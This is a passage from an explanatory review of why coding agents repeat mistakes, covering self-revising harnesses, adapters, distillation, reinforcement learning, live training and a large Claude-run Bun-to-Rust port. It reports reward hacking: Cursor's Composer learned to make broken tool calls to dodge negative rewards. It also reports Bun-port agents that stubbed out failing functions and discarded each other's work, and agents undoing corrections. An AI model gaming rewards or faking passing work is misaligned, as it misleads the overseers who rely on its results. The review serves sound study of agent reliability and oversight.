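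Both methods worked well when the tasks were all of a single type. On 50 SWE-bench bugs, AHE raised the agent's fix rate from 82% to 96%, and Meta-Harness raised it to 94%. On 50 test-writing tasks, both raised the success rate from 82% to 100%. Gains on new tasks would probably be smaller, because each harness was tested on the same tasks used to revise it.

The researchers then took the best harness for one type of task and revised it for another. After five rounds of revision for adding features, the Meta-Harness version fixed 32% of the bugs, down from 94%. After five rounds of revision for writing tests, the Meta-Harness version had lost 98% of its bug-fixing performance and the AHE version had lost all of it.

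Most of the damage came from learned checks. Zhao and colleagues examined the tasks that the agent could solve before the second set of revisions but not after, and linked 87.1% of these failures to checks or requirements that conflicted with the old task. They also added individual changes to the best bug-fixing harness:

| Harness | Bugs fixed | Time per task |
|---|---|---|
| Best bug-fixing version | 96% | 246 s |
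| With a check learned from writing tests | 0% | 416 s |
| With a workflow learned from adding features | 66% | 822 s |
| With time limits learned from adding features | 96% | 440 s |

The check in the second row rejects any submission that changes files other than tests. That rule is sensible when the task is to write a test, but fixing a bug requires changing the source code. The harness therefore rejected every fix, even though the agent's ability to fix bugs hadn't declined.

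Written advice with the same error might have done less harm, because an agent can ignore advice that makes no sense for the task. An automatic check applies every time, so it needs a more precise condition than written advice does. In an early trial, Meta-Harness wrote a condition that distinguished the two types of task, but the condition relied on a fixed phrase in the test-writing prompts. Once the researchers varied the wording, Meta-Harness no longer wrote such conditions.

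A team that lets an agent change its own checks can protect against this by rerunning a sample of old tasks before accepting a revision. The check that rejected all source changes would have failed on the first old task that required a bug fix.

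## Putting lessons into the model's weights

Notes, context files and checks leave the model unchanged, so they help only if the harness supplies the right text or runs the right check. Training changes the weights, which help produce every word of output, so a lesson stored there needs no search and takes up no room in the context. In the running example, a model trained to build the shared package would still have that tendency twenty steps into Tuesday's session, when the missing-module error appears.

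Training only makes some outputs more likely and others less, so the model might still rewrite the imports. The same weights support all of the model's skills, so a change aimed at one mistake can interfere with other skills. Training also usually needs many examples, but Monday's correction was a single sentence. If someone later renames the package, nobody can find that sentence in the weights and delete it.

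### Low-rank adapters

An adapter limits the first and third risks by keeping the new weights separate from the old ones. A language model consists mostly of large matrices (grids of numbers). The usual method, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, freezes a matrix $W$ and adds the product of two thin ones:

$$W' = W + BA$$

Suppose $W$ has 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, or 25 million numbers. At rank 16, $B$ has 16 columns and $A$ has 16 rows, so together they have 160,000 numbers. Unloading the adapter restores $W$ exactly.

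Self-Direction, the system by Kansal and colleagues, uses adapters of this size. It fills $A$ with the input directions that $W$ responds to most strongly, then freezes $A$ and trains only $B$. Since $B$ starts at zero, a new adapter has no effect until training changes $B$.

### The Self-Direction loop

1. **Attempt.** The unchanged model tries the task.
2. **Verify.** The benchmark's grader decides whether the attempt failed. The harness passes on only a broad reason, such as "wrong answer" or "ran out of steps".
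3. **Route.** A router compares the task's description with those stored beside existing adapters. If one is similar enough, the harness skips to step 5.
4. **Reflect and train.** The same model reads its failed trajectory and writes up to 24 short examples, each with an instruction and a good response. It sees neither the correct answer nor the hidden tests. The harness then trains a new adapter on these examples. Writing them takes about seven minutes on average, much longer than the training itself.
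5. **Retry.** The model tries the task again with the adapter loaded.
6. **Fall back.** If the retry fails, the harness unloads the adapter and gives the original model one last attempt, with a statement that it failed before.

This loop would handle the build mistake badly. The agent completed the form on Monday, so a grader would find no failure, and the harness would train nothing unless the developer reported the mistake. On Tuesday, the unchanged model would try the task first and could rewrite the imports again before any adapter loaded. The router would then probably miss the adapter, just as a memory search based on the developer's request would miss a note.

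### Comparison with three plain attempts

On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks with hidden tests, Self-Direction raised the average success rate of a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model from 51.7% to 65.5%. But the loop allows up to three attempts and retries only those that the grader rejects, so a retry can never turn a success into a failure, and three plain attempts with the same grader would have the same advantage.

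| Benchmark | One attempt | Solved at least once in three plain attempts | Self-Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA (research questions) | 38.8% | 49.7% | 55.8% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command line) | 51.7% | 64.0% | 65.5% |
| Claw-Eval (office workflows) | 64.4% | 73.9% | 73.3% |
| MiniWoB++ (browser tasks) | 42% | 55% | 54% |

The loop clearly beat three plain attempts only on GAIA. On Terminal-Bench, it gained 13.8 points, of which 1.5 were a lead over three plain attempts. Kansal and colleagues' own comparison at similar numbers of attempts shows nearly the same lead there (66.3% against 65.3%). It also shows Self-Direction ahead on Claw-Eval, so the order of such close results depends on which runs are included.

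Even on GAIA, the adapters don't account for the whole gain. The loop recovered 28 of 101 initial failures, 21 with an adapter and seven after falling back to the original model.

### The same tasks, three more times

Kansal and colleagues also tested recurrence directly. They retested the agent three times on each of 185 tasks it had failed, allowing up to two full attempts each time. The agent solved 9.7% of the tasks all three times (pass^3) with plain retries and 18.9% with Self-Direction. Even with Self-Direction, it failed about four in five of the tasks again at least once.

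The published percentages imply these numbers of tasks:

| Benchmark | Earlier failures | Plain retry: solved first time / first two / all three | Self-Direction: solved first time / first two / all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 101 | 22 / 10 / 7 | 28 / 22 / 20 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 44 | 12 / 6 / 6 | 13 / 9 / 7 |
| Claw-Eval | 40 | 8 / 6 / 5 | 11 / 9 / 8 |
| Total | 185 | 42 / 22 / 18 | 52 / 40 / 35 |

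Most of the recurring failures had never been fixed. Self-Direction failed 133 of the 185 tasks on the first occasion, and only 17 more later. It solved 35 of the 52 tasks it got right the first time on both later occasions, compared with 18 of 42 for plain retries. So the adapters made success more repeatable, but they did much less for tasks the agent couldn't solve at all.

The overall difference is unlikely to be due to chance. McNemar's test statistic is at least 4.8, above the significance threshold of 3.84, regardless of how the two sets of successes overlap. But 13 of the 17 additional tasks were GAIA questions. On Terminal-Bench, the benchmark closest to coding work, Self-Direction solved one more task than plain retries on all three occasions.

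The test also counts failed tasks rather than repeated mistakes, so an agent could repeat its old mistake on the first attempt, succeed on the second and still count as having avoided it. No arm of the test received the same lessons as text. Since the tasks were identical each time, a harness could have stored each reflection with its task and put it back in the prompt. Comparing the two methods would show whether training the lessons into the weights helped more than putting them in the prompt.

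### Adapters on other tasks

The best evidence that adapters help with related tasks comes from a test across GAIA's difficulty levels. Kansal and colleagues trained 28 adapters on Level 1 questions the agent had failed, then tested this fixed library on 86 harder questions. The agent solved 35 of these at first and 44 after retrying its failures with the most similar adapters. Retrying without adapters raised the total only to 37.

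Some adapters seem to store a general procedure. One came from a failed task about counting publications across many pages of records. It later helped the agent answer a question about Wikipedia by counting all 2,732 revisions of an article, after the agent had found 2,610 on its first attempt. For coding, this suggests that an adapter might learn "check that generated files exist" more easily than one repository's build command, especially since the reflection prompt is written to elicit general procedures.

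Reuse looked weaker when the 165 GAIA questions arrived in random order. Across three router settings, the harness loaded an existing adapter after 282 failures, and 41 of those retries succeeded (14.5%). One plain retry of a GAIA failure succeeds more than 9.6% of the time, and two together recover about 18% to 22%, so the 14.5% success rate is hard to distinguish from that of a plain retry.

Loading the wrong adapter can do harm. When Kansal and colleagues deliberately loaded the least similar adapter, the agent recovered from 9.6% of its failures, fewer than with a plain retry. The router can avoid this when tasks are very different, and with a similarity threshold of 0.55 it never loaded an adapter from another benchmark. Tasks within one repository would be harder to separate, because their descriptions may be similar even when the tasks need opposite lessons.

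### Exploring with memory, answering without it

Another approach uses text memory during training and then removes it. Chen and colleagues, the team that counted identical wrong answers, call their two-stage version LEAF.

In the first, the weights stay fixed while the model tries each training problem 20 times. Its context contains its previous answer, the verdict on that answer and any feedback, such as failed tests. An old answer can lead the model to repeat the same mistake, so LEAF clears this memory every five tries.

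In the second stage, the model acts as both teacher and student. The teacher sees a memory that previously led to a correct answer, while the student sees only the problem. The student writes an answer, and training moves its probabilities for each successive token towards the teacher's. In simplified form, it minimises

$$\sum_i \mathrm{KL}\left(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<i}) \,\Vert\, \pi_{\bar\theta}(\cdot \mid c, y_{<i})\right)$$

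Here $x$ is the problem, $y_{<i}$ is the student's answer so far, and $c$ is the context containing the memory. The bar means the teacher's weights stay fixed during the update. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and is zero when they match. Training therefore makes the model behave more as if the memory were in its context.

Average accuracy over programming, mathematics and science on new problems, with no memory, rose from 59.4% to 64.7% for Qwen3-8B and from 59.9% to 63.0% for Olmo-3-7B. Accuracy on programming alone rose from 19.8% to 25.5% for Qwen3-8B and from 21.3% to 24.1% for Olmo-3-7B. GRPO, a standard form of reinforcement learning, did slightly better on programming with Qwen3-8B (26.0%).

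Some of the gain may come from longer reasoning. After training, the models' answers were 1.6 times as long on average, and among the methods Chen and colleagues compared, those that produced longer answers tended to gain more.

They measured repeated wrong answers during exploration, but these results for the trained models show average accuracy on new problems. To measure recurrence, they could test the trained models on the training problems again and count how often the old wrong answers reappear.

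### Training on tasks that keep failing

Coding models often learn from successful trajectories. In *SWE-Gym*, an early example described in *Cadence* (2026), strong models perform coding tasks and smaller models learn to imitate the results. This training usually discards tasks the strong model never solves.

*FailForge* (Lv, E and colleagues, 2026) found a way to use them. The teacher model, Kimi-K2.6, tried each of 2,401 SWE-Gym tasks five times and failed every attempt at 832 of them. For each of these 832 tasks, the teacher read its failed trajectories together with the correct patch and wrote a general procedure for investigating that kind of problem. GPT-5.4 screened out procedures that gave away the fix. The teacher then tried the task five more times with the procedure in its prompt.

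It solved 218 of the 832 tasks, compared with 119 when given five more attempts without guidance. Lv and colleagues removed the procedures from the successful trajectories and added the trajectories to the training data for a smaller model, Qwen3.5-4B. The table shows how many SWE-bench Verified tasks that model then solved on its first attempt.

| Training data | Failed tasks recovered | Student's success |
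|---|---|---|
| None | – | 54.0% |
| Ordinary successes | – | 59.6% |
| Plus successes from five more plain attempts | 119 | 63.0% |
| Plus successes guided by task-specific hints | 352 | 63.8% |
| Plus successes guided by general procedures | 218 | 66.2% |

About half of the 6.6-point gain over ordinary training came from giving the teacher more attempts. The other 3.2 points are within the run-to-run variation of a single agent's score on this benchmark. With a 9-billion-parameter student, the gain over just giving the teacher more attempts was only 0.8 points.

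The hints recovered the most tasks but produced a weaker student than the general procedures. This may be because the hints transfer less well to other tasks. In a separate test, Lv and colleagues gave the teacher guidance written for a different failed task in the same repository, and the procedures kept 59% of their effect, compared with 21% for the hints. A lesson that reliably fixes one failure may therefore be a poor choice for training.

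FailForge measures average success, not recurrence. The student never made the original mistakes, and the test repositories don't overlap with the training ones. The method also needs a stronger teacher and, for its best result, the correct patch. Without the patch, the student solved 64.2%.

### Rewards for whole sessions

In reinforcement learning, the model practises tasks itself, and training makes rewarded behaviour more likely. *SERA* (2026) points out that a model trained this way isn't limited by a separate teacher's ability, though the process is expensive and often unstable. Reinforcement learning suits coding because tests can supply the reward. *Train What You Deploy* (2026) describes training on outcomes as mainstream for agents.

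A reward for the outcome gives little information about individual mistakes. In its simplest form, the update follows

$$\mathbb{E}\left[R(\tau)\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid c_t)\right]$$

where $R(\tau)$ is the reward for the whole trajectory. Every action $a_t$ receives the same reward. If the reward for Monday's session depends only on the final tests, training would make both the build and the unnecessary rewriting more likely.

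Cursor has run into this problem in long sessions. *Introducing Composer 2.5* gives the example of a model that calls a nonexistent tool, gets an error and then makes hundreds of valid calls, so the one mistake barely affects the final reward. Cursor's training process therefore inserts a hint at the point of the mistake, such as a list of the available tools, and calculates how the hint changes the model's probabilities. It then trains the model to match those probabilities without the hint. This is LEAF's teacher-and-student method, applied only to the turn with the mistake.

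That makes it a promising way to stop a specific mistake from recurring, but Cursor reports benchmark scores rather than how often the model still calls missing tools. A team would also need to identify the wrong decision before writing a hint.

Guidance may also have to change during training. *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (2026) notes that the flaws in a model's repairs vary between tasks and shift as the model learns. In its method, a separate teacher writes new guidance from recent trajectories. The method outperformed GRPO training with a fixed, human-designed harness in average success on three benchmarks.

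### Training on live use

Cursor also trains on developers' responses. It first did this with Tab, its autocomplete model, and Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain describe the work in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*. According to Cursor, by September 2025 a new version of Tab made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate.

In March 2026, Jackson and colleagues compared versions of the coding agent Composer 1.5 on real users. Live training led to a 2.28% increase in a measure of how often the agent's edits stayed in the codebase, and a 3.13% decrease in dissatisfied follow-up messages. The second figure is closer to a measure of corrections, but it doesn't distinguish a new mistake from one the same developer had corrected the day before.

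Training on live responses can also create new bad habits. Cursor at first discarded examples with invalid tool calls, so its Composer model learned to avoid a negative reward by making a broken call on tasks it was likely to fail. The model also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because the reward didn't penalise code it hadn't written. A measure that counted only bad edits would have shown this as an improvement. Cursor corrected the rewards in both cases, and it tests each new version for regressions before release.

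### Interference and forgetting

Training a model on new material can damage its older abilities, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. The recent experiments produced several warning signs but did not thoroughly test what happens as corrections accumulate.

Kansal and colleagues trained the lessons from many GAIA failures into one shared adapter, which recovered 16.7% of the failures. Separate adapters recovered 20.8% on their own, or 27.7% with the fallback. Too little capacity doesn't seem to explain the difference, because increasing the shared adapter's rank from 16 to 64 lowered its recovery rate to 14.6%. The lessons may have interfered with each other.

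Training on correct examples can make a model worse. As a comparison for LEAF, Chen and colleagues had the models rewrite their successful answers as clean solutions, then trained them directly on those. Mathematics accuracy fell from 84.1% to 76.9% for Qwen3-8B and from 89.1% to 81.3% for Olmo-3-7B, even though the training problems were also mathematics. Chen and colleagues suggest that the solutions differed too much from what the models would have written without the memory. LEAF, which trains on the student's own answers, raised accuracy on the same test.

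A model can also become tied to the harness used in training. When Lv and colleagues trained models only on trajectories from OpenHands, an open coding agent, the models invented OpenHands-style tool calls in Claude Code. Adding 100 Claude Code trajectories to the training data addressed the problem. On a multilingual set of coding tasks in Claude Code, FailForge raised the 9-billion-parameter model's first-attempt success from 48.0% to 51.0%, but the share of tasks it solved at least once in five attempts fell from 74.7% to 71.3%. The drop is small enough to be chance, but measuring only first-attempt success would have missed it.

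Self-Direction keeps the base model and the earlier adapters frozen, so it doesn't overwrite anything. It also makes its first attempt at every task without an adapter, so adapters can't degrade existing skills on that attempt. A system that loaded adapters from the start could prevent more mistakes, but its first attempt could be worse whenever the router picked the wrong adapter.

A better test would train corrections into one model, one at a time. After each one, researchers would retest all the earlier corrections and a sample of unrelated tasks. They would also need to change some of the facts, such as the shared package's name, and measure how much training it takes to reverse the old lesson.

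A developer can remove a lesson stored in a separate adapter by deleting a file. If the lesson was trained into the whole model, the developer has to train against it or return to an earlier version, which also discards everything the model learned since. However, each adapter fits only the model it was trained on, so a new model needs new adapters. At about eight minutes each, rebuilding 100 of them would take roughly 14 hours on one data-centre chip, whereas a line in AGENTS.md would carry over unchanged.

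## What recurrence means for long-running work

None of these remedies eliminates recurrence, so anyone who gives an agent weeks of work should expect some repeated mistakes. A developer who is watching loses a few minutes when the agent rewrites the wrong imports. The same mistake does far more damage when it recurs over 200 unattended sessions or in dozens of copies running at once, and running the agent again or adding a reviewer may help less than expected.

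### Retries, copies and shared memory

Suppose an agent chooses the wrong approach 10% of the time, so a team runs three copies and takes the majority answer. If the copies' errors are independent, two or more will be wrong at once only 2.8% of the time. But if the errors come from particular situations that the model always gets wrong, all three copies will fail in those situations, and the vote will still be wrong 10% of the time. Voting reduces only random errors, so it would not have removed the invented package names that appeared in all ten reruns.

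Shared mistakes also make bad days worse. If $N$ copies face the same situation and each goes wrong with probability $p$, the number that fail has a variance of

$$Np(1-p)\,[1+(N-1)\rho]$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between copies. With 64 copies and a 10% error rate, an average of 6.4 fail whatever the correlation is. The standard deviation is 2.4 if they fail independently, but 12.3 if $\rho$ is 0.40, the value Ye and colleagues measured for retries of the same failed repair. In the second case, most situations cause almost no trouble and a few defeat a large share of the copies at once.

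A shared memory store can make mistakes correlated across copies that previously erred independently. Suppose a false lesson causes a mistake at 40% of opportunities. It affects only one copy if it is in that copy's private notes, but if all 64 copies read it from a shared store, it would mislead about 26 of them the next time each has an opportunity. Correct lessons spread just as widely, so sharing increases both the harm from false lessons and the benefit from correct ones. Deleting a false lesson may not fix the problem, because the store can pick it up again from sessions that acted on it.

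### Two hundred sessions and a reviewer

Suppose an agent works through 200 sessions, and each has a 10% chance of presenting an opportunity to repeat one known mistake. The agent will have about 20 opportunities. At a recurrence rate of 50%, it will repeat the mistake about 10 times. At the 37% rate from the earlier example of an imperfect memory system, it will repeat the mistake about 7 times.

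A reviewer who catches 90% of repeats would miss, on average, 1 of the 10 or 0.7 of the 7. But a reviewer may tire of the same fault and, for example, catch the first repeat 90% of the time and each later one five percentage points less often than the one before.

| | 50% recurrence | 37% recurrence |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats in 200 sessions | 10 | 7 |
| Missed by a steady reviewer | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Missed by a tiring reviewer | 3.25 | 1.75 |
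| Missed by a reviewer who never recognises this fault | 10 | 7 |

With the tiring reviewer, preventing 30% of the repeats prevents 46% of the misses. The five points are made up, and some reviewers would instead get better at spotting a familiar fault. A model reviewer doesn't tire, but it may be closer to the last row. Its 90% catch rate could mean that it always catches nine kinds of mistake and never the tenth. If the same model wrote the code, the tenth may be the kind it keeps making.

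The improvement would be hard to see in practice. Even if sessions are independent, an agent with the lower recurrence rate has about a 30% chance of having at least as many repeats over 200 sessions as one with the higher rate.

### Agents that extend their own code

Mistakes that stay in the code are a different problem because later sessions have to build on them. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) had agents write 36 programs from scratch and then extend them in stages called checkpoints, 196 in all. Each checkpoint adds requirements and starts a new session, in which the agent sees its earlier code but not its earlier conversation. The agent never sees the tests.

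They measured how far a program's complexity had collected in a few tangled functions. For a function $f$, let $\text{CC}(f)$ be the number of independent paths through it and $\text{SLOC}(f)$ its lines of code. Then

$$\text{mass}(f) = \text{CC}(f)\sqrt{\text{SLOC}(f)}$$

and structural erosion is the share of the program's total mass in functions with a CC above 10. Erosion rose over the course of 77% of the runs. In one program, Claude Opus 4.7's main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints. By the end, it handled seven options with two nearly identical branches each and no shared helper function. This looks like one poor decision made repeatedly, but the benchmark doesn't count decisions, so it gives no recurrence rate.

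Erosion also rose in 53% of 473 human-written repositories, where its average level was about half that in the agents' code. Orlanski and colleagues calculate that agents' code erodes five times as fast. That figure is a poor guide to relative speed because it compares the change in agents' code over a whole new set of requirements with the change in human code between two sampled commits.

It is also unclear how much erosion hurts the agents' own later work. Erosion had almost no correlation with the pass rate at the next checkpoint (−0.018) and only a weak one with that checkpoint's cost (0.167). It may mainly harm people who later have to read the code.

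Newer models have made little difference to the results. As of November 2026, GPT-6 Astra led the leaderboard for Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* on the strictest measure, the share of checkpoints at which a model passes every test, including those from earlier checkpoints. It scored 16.3% (32 checkpoints), compared with 14.8% (29) for GPT-5.5 in the original study. Average erosion was 0.56 for GPT-6 Astra and 0.49 for GPT-5.5. Among other recent entries, it ranged from 0.47 for Claude Fable 5.1 to 0.79 for GPT-6 Sol at medium effort.

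GPT-6 Astra passed all the new tests at 62 checkpoints, but at 30 of those the program failed a test from an earlier checkpoint. Either an old fault was still there or the agent had broken something that used to work. A team that tested only each session's new feature would have accepted the work at all 30.

Written guidance improved the code's structure but not its correctness. When Orlanski and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 a list of bad habits to avoid, its average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, but the share of checkpoints at which it passed every test also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. With GPT-5.3 Codex, erosion fell from 0.64 to 0.42 and the pass rate stayed at 11.2%. The guidance mostly made the programs cleaner at the start. Of the three models tested, only GPT-5.4 finished with better-structured code than it started with.

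### Experience from earlier research tasks

The agents in SlopCodeBench kept their code but not their conversation history. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (Qin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that kept both. Five agents built prediction models in series of three to five related tasks, with 30 minutes per task. One version of each agent kept its conversation and files from task to task, and the other started each task afresh.

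Agents that kept their experience worked faster. A quarter of the way through a task, their best solutions led by an average of 24.0 points on a 100-point scale, but by the deadline the lead had shrunk to 1.2 points. Experience raised the score of Claude Sonnet 4.6's final submissions by 7.6 points and changed the other four agents' scores by between −0.9 and +0.4. Most of the speedup came from reaching a first working solution sooner. Experience therefore helps most when time is short, at least in series this brief.

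Experience also changed how often attempts failed outright, which is a closer measure of repeated mistakes. The share of failed attempts fell from 30.7% to 7.7% for Sonnet 4.6 and from 11.4% to 1.8% for Kimi K3, but rose from 1.7% to 8.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These shares include new failures as well as repeats.

In a separate test, agents started fresh but received written notes from earlier tasks. The notes raised Sonnet 4.6's final score by 14.7 points compared with no notes. Notes from unrelated tasks raised it by 14.9 points, so the relevant lessons can't explain the gain, although the test covered only four tasks with one run each.

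One case shows why a low recurrence rate is not enough to judge a lesson by. Claude Opus 5 began a task with a long computation, ran out of time and submitted nothing. It correctly identified the cause and wrote itself a rule to save a valid solution within about three minutes. It never missed a submission again in that series, so by recurrence alone the lesson was a complete success. But on a later task it trained one simple model on part of the data and scored 0.978, while the version without the rule combined eleven models and scored 0.998. Other work on the same machine also affected the timing, so the rule may not explain the whole gap.

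### Corrections that come undone

A corrected mistake can return even within one run. *SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026) saved 129 situations in which an agent had just made an error, such as enabling roaming on the wrong phone line. Twelve models then continued from those points, operating simulated services and apps rather than writing code.

The models corrected 2% of the errors unaided, and still only 2% when told that an error had occurred or exactly where it was. When given a description of the error and guidance on repairing it, they corrected 11%, and the best model, GPT-6.1 Sol, corrected 43%. Some of the errors counted in these rates were impossible to fix.

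In runs with repair guidance, agents later undid 13 of 84 corrections in one test environment, 4 of 58 in another and 1 of 26 in the third. When the researchers' software made the correction for the agent, the agent still undid it at least once in 20 of 180 runs. A regression test could catch such reversals in a codebase.

Checking only whether the agent completed its task would miss much of the damage. In one environment, 40 of the 84 runs that completed the task left the original error, such as a duplicate payment, uncorrected.

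Dokme and colleagues also looked for the point at which an error became impossible to repair. In the nine cases where they could identify it exactly, it was the erroneous action itself, so even an immediate review would have come too late. Another 14 errors remained fixable until the end of the run.

### The port of Bun to Rust

Long-running work can succeed despite all this. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how copies of Claude translated the 535,496 lines of Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, from the language Zig into Rust. One engineer oversaw up to 64 copies working at once, and the port took 11 days and about $165,000 of computation at list prices. Sumner estimates that it would have taken three engineers a year. He works at Anthropic, which owns Bun, but Willison (2026) provides outside evidence that the port is in use. He found the names of 563 of its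 Rust source files in an installed copy of Claude Code.

The project had unusually strong safeguards. Bun's tests were written in TypeScript, so they could run unchanged against the new version, and on one platform they made almost 1.4 million checks. Before merging the port, Sumner required every test to pass on every platform and confirmed that none had been skipped. Two other copies of Claude reviewed each change solely to find faults, without seeing the author's reasoning. Sumner tried the process on three files before applying it to all 1,448.

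The copies made the same mistakes from the start. Two minutes into the full translation, they were disrupting each other's work with commands that set aside or discarded uncommitted changes. Later, when told to get the code to compile, they replaced functions that had errors with empty stand-ins and wrote long comments to justify workarounds. Sumner corrected the copies all at once. He had Claude change their shared instructions to forbid the harmful commands, and he told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation. The stand-ins and long comments stopped within a few hours of the second change. Shared instructions spread the corrections here, but they can also spread a bad lesson to every copy.

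Besides giving instructions, he had the operating system limit the tests' use of memory and processing power, because some tests wrote gigabytes to disk or started thousands of processes. The machine still ran out of disk space and crashed several times.

The port introduced 19 known regressions, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one, a necessary step sat inside a debugging check. Zig runs this check in every build, but Rust leaves its equivalent out of release builds, so the step was missing from the released program. A model used to the Zig meaning could easily repeat this kind of mistake and miss it in review. Sumner doesn't report how many similar mistakes the reviewers caught, so 19 may be a small fraction of the total.

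A port is also a favourable case because the old program already defines the correct behaviour. The agents in SlopCodeBench had only a written description, with no visible tests or reviewer. Sumner also spent most of the 11 days watching the work and adjusting the process. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* puts the first translation at about two days, so most of the time went into getting the code to compile and pass its tests. Nobody ran the port without the reviewers or the trial, so we can't tell which safeguards were essential.

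### Conditions for delegation

A team deciding whether to leave an agent alone for weeks should first measure recurrence separately for severe mistakes. This condition rests on arithmetic. Suppose an agent has 20 opportunities to repeat a mistake that deletes user data, and its recurrence rate is only 5%. The chance of at least one repeat is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} = 64\%$$

An average over all known mistakes could improve while the rate for this one stayed the same. To bring the chance below 1%, the recurrence rate would have to be about 0.05%. Showing this by testing would take about 6,000 independent trials with no repeat, because $n$ such trials only rule out rates above roughly $3/n$ with 95% confidence.

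The team therefore needs a check that runs before any irreversible action and can block it. At 5% recurrence, a check that stops 99% of attempts would reduce the chance of at least one repeat over those 20 opportunities to about 1%. Withholding the permissions the action requires is simpler, and a tested backup can make some otherwise irreversible actions reversible. The nine SecondChance cases support checking beforehand, because repair was impossible immediately after the error. There is also experimental evidence that automatic checks make coding agents follow project rules more often. But none of these studies measured how often such checks prevent irreversible damage by coding agents, so the rest of the case for using them relies on reasoning.

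People should also be able to review and reverse changes to memory. There is fairly good evidence that these changes can do harm, since repeated rewriting damaged memories in controlled tests and Opus 5 applied a correct rule too strongly. The evidence for particular safeguards is weaker. Qin and colleagues suggest recording where each lesson came from, when it applies and what evidence would justify revising it, but they didn't test these measures. When many copies of an agent are running, it also makes sense to give a new lesson to a few of them before sharing it with the rest, much as Sumner tried his process on three files, though this suggestion is based on one successful project.

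Finally, the team should retest known mistakes whenever the model or the memory changes. The evidence for this is indirect but consistent. Keeping experience reduced failed attempts for two agents but increased them for a third, and newer models on the SlopCodeBench leaderboard don't reliably write better-structured code than older ones, so a result from one combination of model and memory may not hold for the next. The retest can reuse saved opportunities from earlier sessions, along with some ordinary tasks to detect lessons that now make the agent too cautious. A small retest detects only large changes. If the agent avoids a mistake in all of 20 independent trials, its recurrence rate could still be as high as 14%.
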